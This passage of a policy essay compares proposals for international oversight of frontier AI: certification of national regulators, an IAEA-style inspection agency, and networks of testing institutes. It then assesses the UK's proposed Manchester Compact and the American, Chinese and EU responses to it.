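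This work has given governments better methods and staff who know one another. After an escape, the British institute might well hear about it first from an American colleague. But the exercises examine what a model can do, usually with the developer's consent or using a model that anyone can download. None of them gives an institute the right to see a company's records of an internal test that went wrong.

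## Proposals for an international backstop for frontier AI

Since at least 2020, researchers have been proposing international bodies that would go beyond joint testing. Three designs are prominent: an organisation that certifies national regulators, an agency with its own inspectors, and a network of testing institutes that accept one another's results. The table shows how each might work. The details of the network are partly inferred, because its supporters have described it less fully.

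| | Certification of regulators | Inspection agency | Shared tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supervises the developer day to day | National regulator | National regulator, with visits from international auditors | National regulator or testing institute |
| What triggers the higher body | An audit of the country | A planned audit or signs of a breach | A doubtful result or a peer review of an institute |
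| What it may demand | Proof that the country has adequate rules and enforces them | Access to data centres to run tests | The evidence behind a test |
| What follows a refusal | Other countries restrict trade | Referral to a political body, such as the UN Security Council | Other institutes reject the results and ask to test the model themselves |
| Who must join | A few large markets at first | The United States and China | The United States and at least one other large market |

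### Certifying national regulators

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would audit countries and leave oversight of companies to their national regulators. It would set minimum standards and certify countries that had put them into law and could enforce them. Military and intelligence systems would be exempt. Its models included ICAO's audits of aviation regulators and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that assesses how well countries fight money laundering.

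Under the proposed licensing scheme, a developer would have to describe a large model's data, hardware and training method to its national regulator before building the model. Operators of data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips would also need a licence, and could not supply computing power to unlicensed developers. A country without enough experts could ask the international body to monitor its companies, much as an EU government can ask EASA to take over supervision of an airline.

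A country that failed an audit would lose trade. Certified countries would refuse to import products that relied on AI from an uncertified country, and could stop selling it chips. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) distinguishes a basic version, in which each country chooses whether to impose these restrictions, from a strong one, in which a country must write them into its own law to be certified. The strong version addresses the common problem that every government would prefer another to bear the cost of sanctions. Its main risk, which Trager and colleagues acknowledge, is that if one large market left, others might follow.

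Suppose a country earns $100 billion a year from AI exports, and lax rules save its developers $8 billion. If certified countries buy 5% of those exports, exclusion from their markets costs it $5 billion, so it does better to keep its lax rules. If they buy 10%, exclusion costs $10 billion, and it does better to tighten its rules. A few large markets could therefore start the scheme without waiting for everyone else, as Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*. But this calculation leaves out the cost to the buyers. If the excluded country makes the best models, they may readmit it before it tightens its rules.

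Some evidence suggests that such audits change laws. By 2022, 76% of countries complied with FATF's recommendations, up from 36% ten years earlier, although Trager and colleagues concede that the effect on money laundering is hard to measure. FATF also has a milder penalty than a trade ban, its *grey list* (2026). Countries on the list commit to fixing specific weaknesses by agreed dates and accept closer monitoring in the meantime. An AI organisation could use a similar list as a first warning.

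The most serious objection that Trager and colleagues discuss is that governments might use the organisation to learn the secrets of leading developers abroad. They propose letting only the national regulator see a developer's files, so that it acts as a "firewall". This would protect secrets but make the organisation's auditors dependent on the regulator they were auditing. Auditors who saw only a regulator's procedures could miss a mistake like the FAA's over the 737 MAX.

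### An agency with its own inspectors

International inspectors could examine a developer's systems without relying on the national regulator's account. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a range of options, from countries reporting on themselves, to audits of countries, to inspections of this kind, which are the most intrusive. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders were among those who suggested an international agency with inspection powers.

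A more recent version, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), combines the agency with national regulation. At first, the agency would help countries agree on standards and would audit their compliance. Later, governments could let its auditors into data centres to run tests. This gradual approach makes sense because governments are reluctant to give up control. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) had already identified this difficulty when it proposed an international organisation that would begin as a forum for debate.

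These proposals are modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the agency. Its inspectors check the declarations with measurements, seals and cameras, and look for signs of undeclared work. If they find a serious problem, the agency's board of member states decides whether the country has broken its obligations. The board can then report the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

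This can take years. An Iranian opposition group revealed a secret uranium enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002. The board found Iran in breach in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed its first sanctions that December. A frontier model would be obsolete long before such a process ended.

Trager and colleagues point out a bigger problem with the comparison. The treaty's inspections check only the claims of countries without nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers allow some voluntarily, but they mainly agreed on a system for checking everyone else. An AI agency would need to inspect the United States and China first, and each can veto Security Council action. The nuclear powers also share an interest in keeping the number of nuclear states small, whereas the two leading AI countries are competing mainly with each other.

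Nuclear material is also easier to track than an AI model. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and a loss that large should show up in the accounts. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, leaves the original in place. AI chips are more like plutonium because inspectors can count them, and Trager and colleagues recommend exploring a registry of who owns them. The registry would show who could train a large model but not what they were training. It would also be less useful against a stolen model, since running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

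Secrets would be hardest to protect during inspections, because an inspector who learned a better training method would still know it after leaving. The 2025 proposal recommends pilot projects to develop inspection methods that do not leak information. The IAEA's experience with intelligence reports is somewhat encouraging. The agency restricted the reports to a few staff, punished leaks and let governments brief its director general privately. Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, whose research Trager and colleagues cite, argue that these precautions led governments to share more intelligence. But governments chose which reports to give the IAEA, whereas AI inspectors would need to see information that developers would prefer to withhold.

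### Accepting one another's tests

The testing of electrical equipment offers a precedent for sharing AI test results. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for such equipment, organises peer reviews among testing bodies and does not let countries repeat tests that another body has already done. Under a similar arrangement for AI, the EU's AI Office could use the British institute's test of a model's hacking ability and free its own staff for other work. Fewer people would also need access to an unreleased model.

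Tests matter only if someone can act on a bad result. The EU can restrict a model, but the American and British institutes cannot. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty requiring audits of models above a computing threshold, covering the models' abilities and their developers' security and management. A network of national institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. This would give the institutes much of the power of an inspection agency without creating a large new one, but governments would have to give up nearly as much control as they would to such an agency.

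An agreement limited to friendly countries would be quicker to set up, and its members would trust one another with more information. Trager and colleagues object that countries left out would have less reason to respect its standards. The best reply, which they also give, is that a small group can adopt strict rules for itself while a larger group agrees on basic ones.

A ban on repeating tests would be a mistake for AI. Testing methods are still too immature to rely on one institute, as the differing American and British results for OpenAI's o1 suggest. It would be better for a second institute to repeat a sample of the tests, as the American regulator does for cars.

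Institutes would also need to know how the others test, because a government can hardly accept another's results without having seen the method. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the framework was still unpublished.

### How the designs suit frontier AI

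According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), just a few companies in the United States and China develop the most advanced AI. This makes the practical work easier, because a single expert team could get to know every leading developer, but enforcement is harder because no backstop can do much about those companies if their governments refuse to cooperate. The Carnegie Endowment also considers it unclear whether Britain will have access to the most capable models, and on what terms. A country worried about losing access is unlikely to respond to an auditor's criticism of an American regulator by banning American AI.

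Certification would be more useful against a third country that tried to attract developers with weak rules. Such a country would need foreign chips and customers, so a trade ban would hurt it more than anyone else. Similarly, aviation sanctions worked on Thailand but could not discipline the FAA.

A trade ban is hard to apply to models that a company uses only internally, because there is no product to stop at the border. Certification could still cover them if the standards required a licence before training, since a country that ignored unreleased models would fail its audit. Inspectors could examine the models directly. A network of institutes could count on seeing them only if developers were required to provide access.

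Once someone has copied a model's weights, none of these bodies can get them back. The only real protection is to prevent the theft, so any international standard should cover security from the start of training. Rapid reporting of thefts would at least let governments prepare for misuse of the model.

Certification is the proposal that rapid progress makes most difficult. Even a yearly audit of an AI regulator, far more frequent than ICAO's audits, could miss several generations of models. Fixed thresholds also go out of date. Trager and colleagues suggested in 2023 that licensing might start at 10²⁴ computing operations, whereas the three American state laws now start at 10²⁶. If a better training method cuts the computing needed by a factor of ten, a model that once took 2 × 10²⁶ operations takes 2 × 10²⁵, and the state laws no longer cover it even though its abilities are the same. The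 developer that invented the method has a strong reason to keep it secret, so the people who set the threshold may not know that it needs changing.

Shared tests adapt best to rapid change, because institutes can measure what a model can do and rewrite a test without renegotiating a treaty, but they are the weakest of the three designs when a developer refuses to cooperate. A reasonable combination would use the institutes' tests to decide which models need attention and leave the power to act on the results with national regulators, though for now that power exists mainly in the EU.

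### The Manchester Compact

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the UK's G20 presidency to reach a global agreement on AI. He first presented Britain as an "honest broker" in September 2026, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that he wanted G20 leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" when they meet in the city on 27 and 28 November 2027.

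10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public good, and dangerous uses are kept out of the wrong hands.

The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. In a letter that he cited to the committee, the institute warned that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

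So far, the compact leaves all enforcement to national authorities. Downing Street has not said who would receive the incident reports, who would choose the independent experts, or what would happen to a developer that turned them away. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, an article on the Greek news site enikos.gr that relays a Politico analysis, describes a two-stage plan. Companies would largely police the first standards themselves. A formal agreement on regulation would come later, and would probably meet resistance from the United States, China or both.

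This proposal most closely resembles a network of institutes, with less power than the 2025 treaty proposal would give them. Even a modest version would be worthwhile if it led to more testing and faster reports. But Britain would be asking other countries for commitments that it cannot enforce at home, because it still has no law on frontier AI. A short British law on incident reports and access for independent testers would make the proposal more credible, and Parliament could pass it without waiting for the G20.

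The timetable is another weakness. Burnham himself told the committee that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards, yet a former British G20 negotiator expects detailed talks to begin only in 2027. Andrew Strait, who worked at the AI Security Institute until August, told Politico that fully developed standards would take years. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, said the four principles needed much more work.

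### The American, Chinese and European responses

The US government does not appear to have replied directly to the compact by early December, but its general position is clear. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The article also reports that the American testing centre receives about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British institute's budget.

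The United States had already secured a different agreement in the G20. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) describes the Carolina Principles, which call on governments to regulate AI sector by sector and avoid creating new regulatory bodies. Ministers agreed on them in September, and leaders are due to adopt them in December. All G20 members backed them, including China and the European members, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*. An international inspection agency would plainly conflict with these principles, but an agreement between existing institutes might not, especially since the principles also encourage governments and companies to work together on vetting new technology.

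At home, the Trump administration relies on an accord with the companies. On 3 December it met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates for carrying it out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company agreed that by the end of 2026 it would form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety. Each will also aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by 31 January 2027. These measures resemble the independent checks Burnham called for, but the companies choose and pay the auditors, as carmakers did with their testing services. The accord would be more useful to other countries if the auditors had to share serious findings with foreign institutes.

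China has not publicly answered the compact either, and it prefers a different forum. A foreign ministry spokesperson said in September that China supports the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026)). Relations with Britain are also strained. On 4 November, after a British agency warned of Chinese hacking with AI, another spokesperson said such claims would damage Britain's credibility in global cooperation on AI safety (Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026)).

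China is also building its own organisation. Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) reports that 29 countries, not including the United States, signed an agreement in Shanghai in July to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Ludovika, a Hungarian university site, noted that month that the organisation's founding document was not yet public, so outsiders could not tell what powers it would have. The United States reportedly planned to tell members of its own AI partnership that they could not join similar initiatives, and China objected that countries may choose their partners (Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026)). The United States took part only at working level in the UN's summer talks on AI, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*. The G20's main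 advantage is that the United States and China already belong to it.

The EU does not appear to have taken an official position on the compact. It has little reason to oppose the guardrails, because they overlap with duties that developers already have under the AI Act. It could also gain information about models that developers use only in California. Supporting the Carolina Principles required little of the EU because it had already created the AI Office.

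If Washington or Beijing refuses to join, Britain could still work with other middle powers, countries with some influence but no leading AI industry. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that Britain should help advance this cooperation. Such a group could share testing staff and, if it included the EU, make access to a large market depend on good evidence. It could not force an American laboratory to open its internal test records.

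The most promising part of the compact is therefore the duty to report incidents quickly. If governments agreed to pass these reports to one another's institutes under strict confidentiality, they would not need a new regulator or a common view on every risk. They would still need American cooperation, and California and Illinois would have to let their officials send reports abroad.
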